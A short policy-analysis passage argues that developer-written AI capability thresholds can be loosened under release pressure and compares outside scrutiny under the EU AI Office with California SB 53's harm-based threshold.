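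The main objection to capability thresholds is that developers usually write them, decide when a model has reached them, and can change them afterwards. Some changes are reasonable, because a threshold written in 2023 may have measured the wrong thing. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. But a company that is about to miss a release date has an incentive to loosen its thresholds. Outsiders can guard against this by comparing each new version with the last and asking whether the company's existing models would have passed under the old rules.

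The EU's system allows more outside scrutiny because developers have to send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but two companies could still put equally capable models in different tiers. A common standard based on harm would make their ratings easier to compare. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, California's SB 53 already has one, set at more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in property damage. But judging whether a model is likely to cause that much harm would require estimating likelihoods, which capability thresholds let developers avoid.
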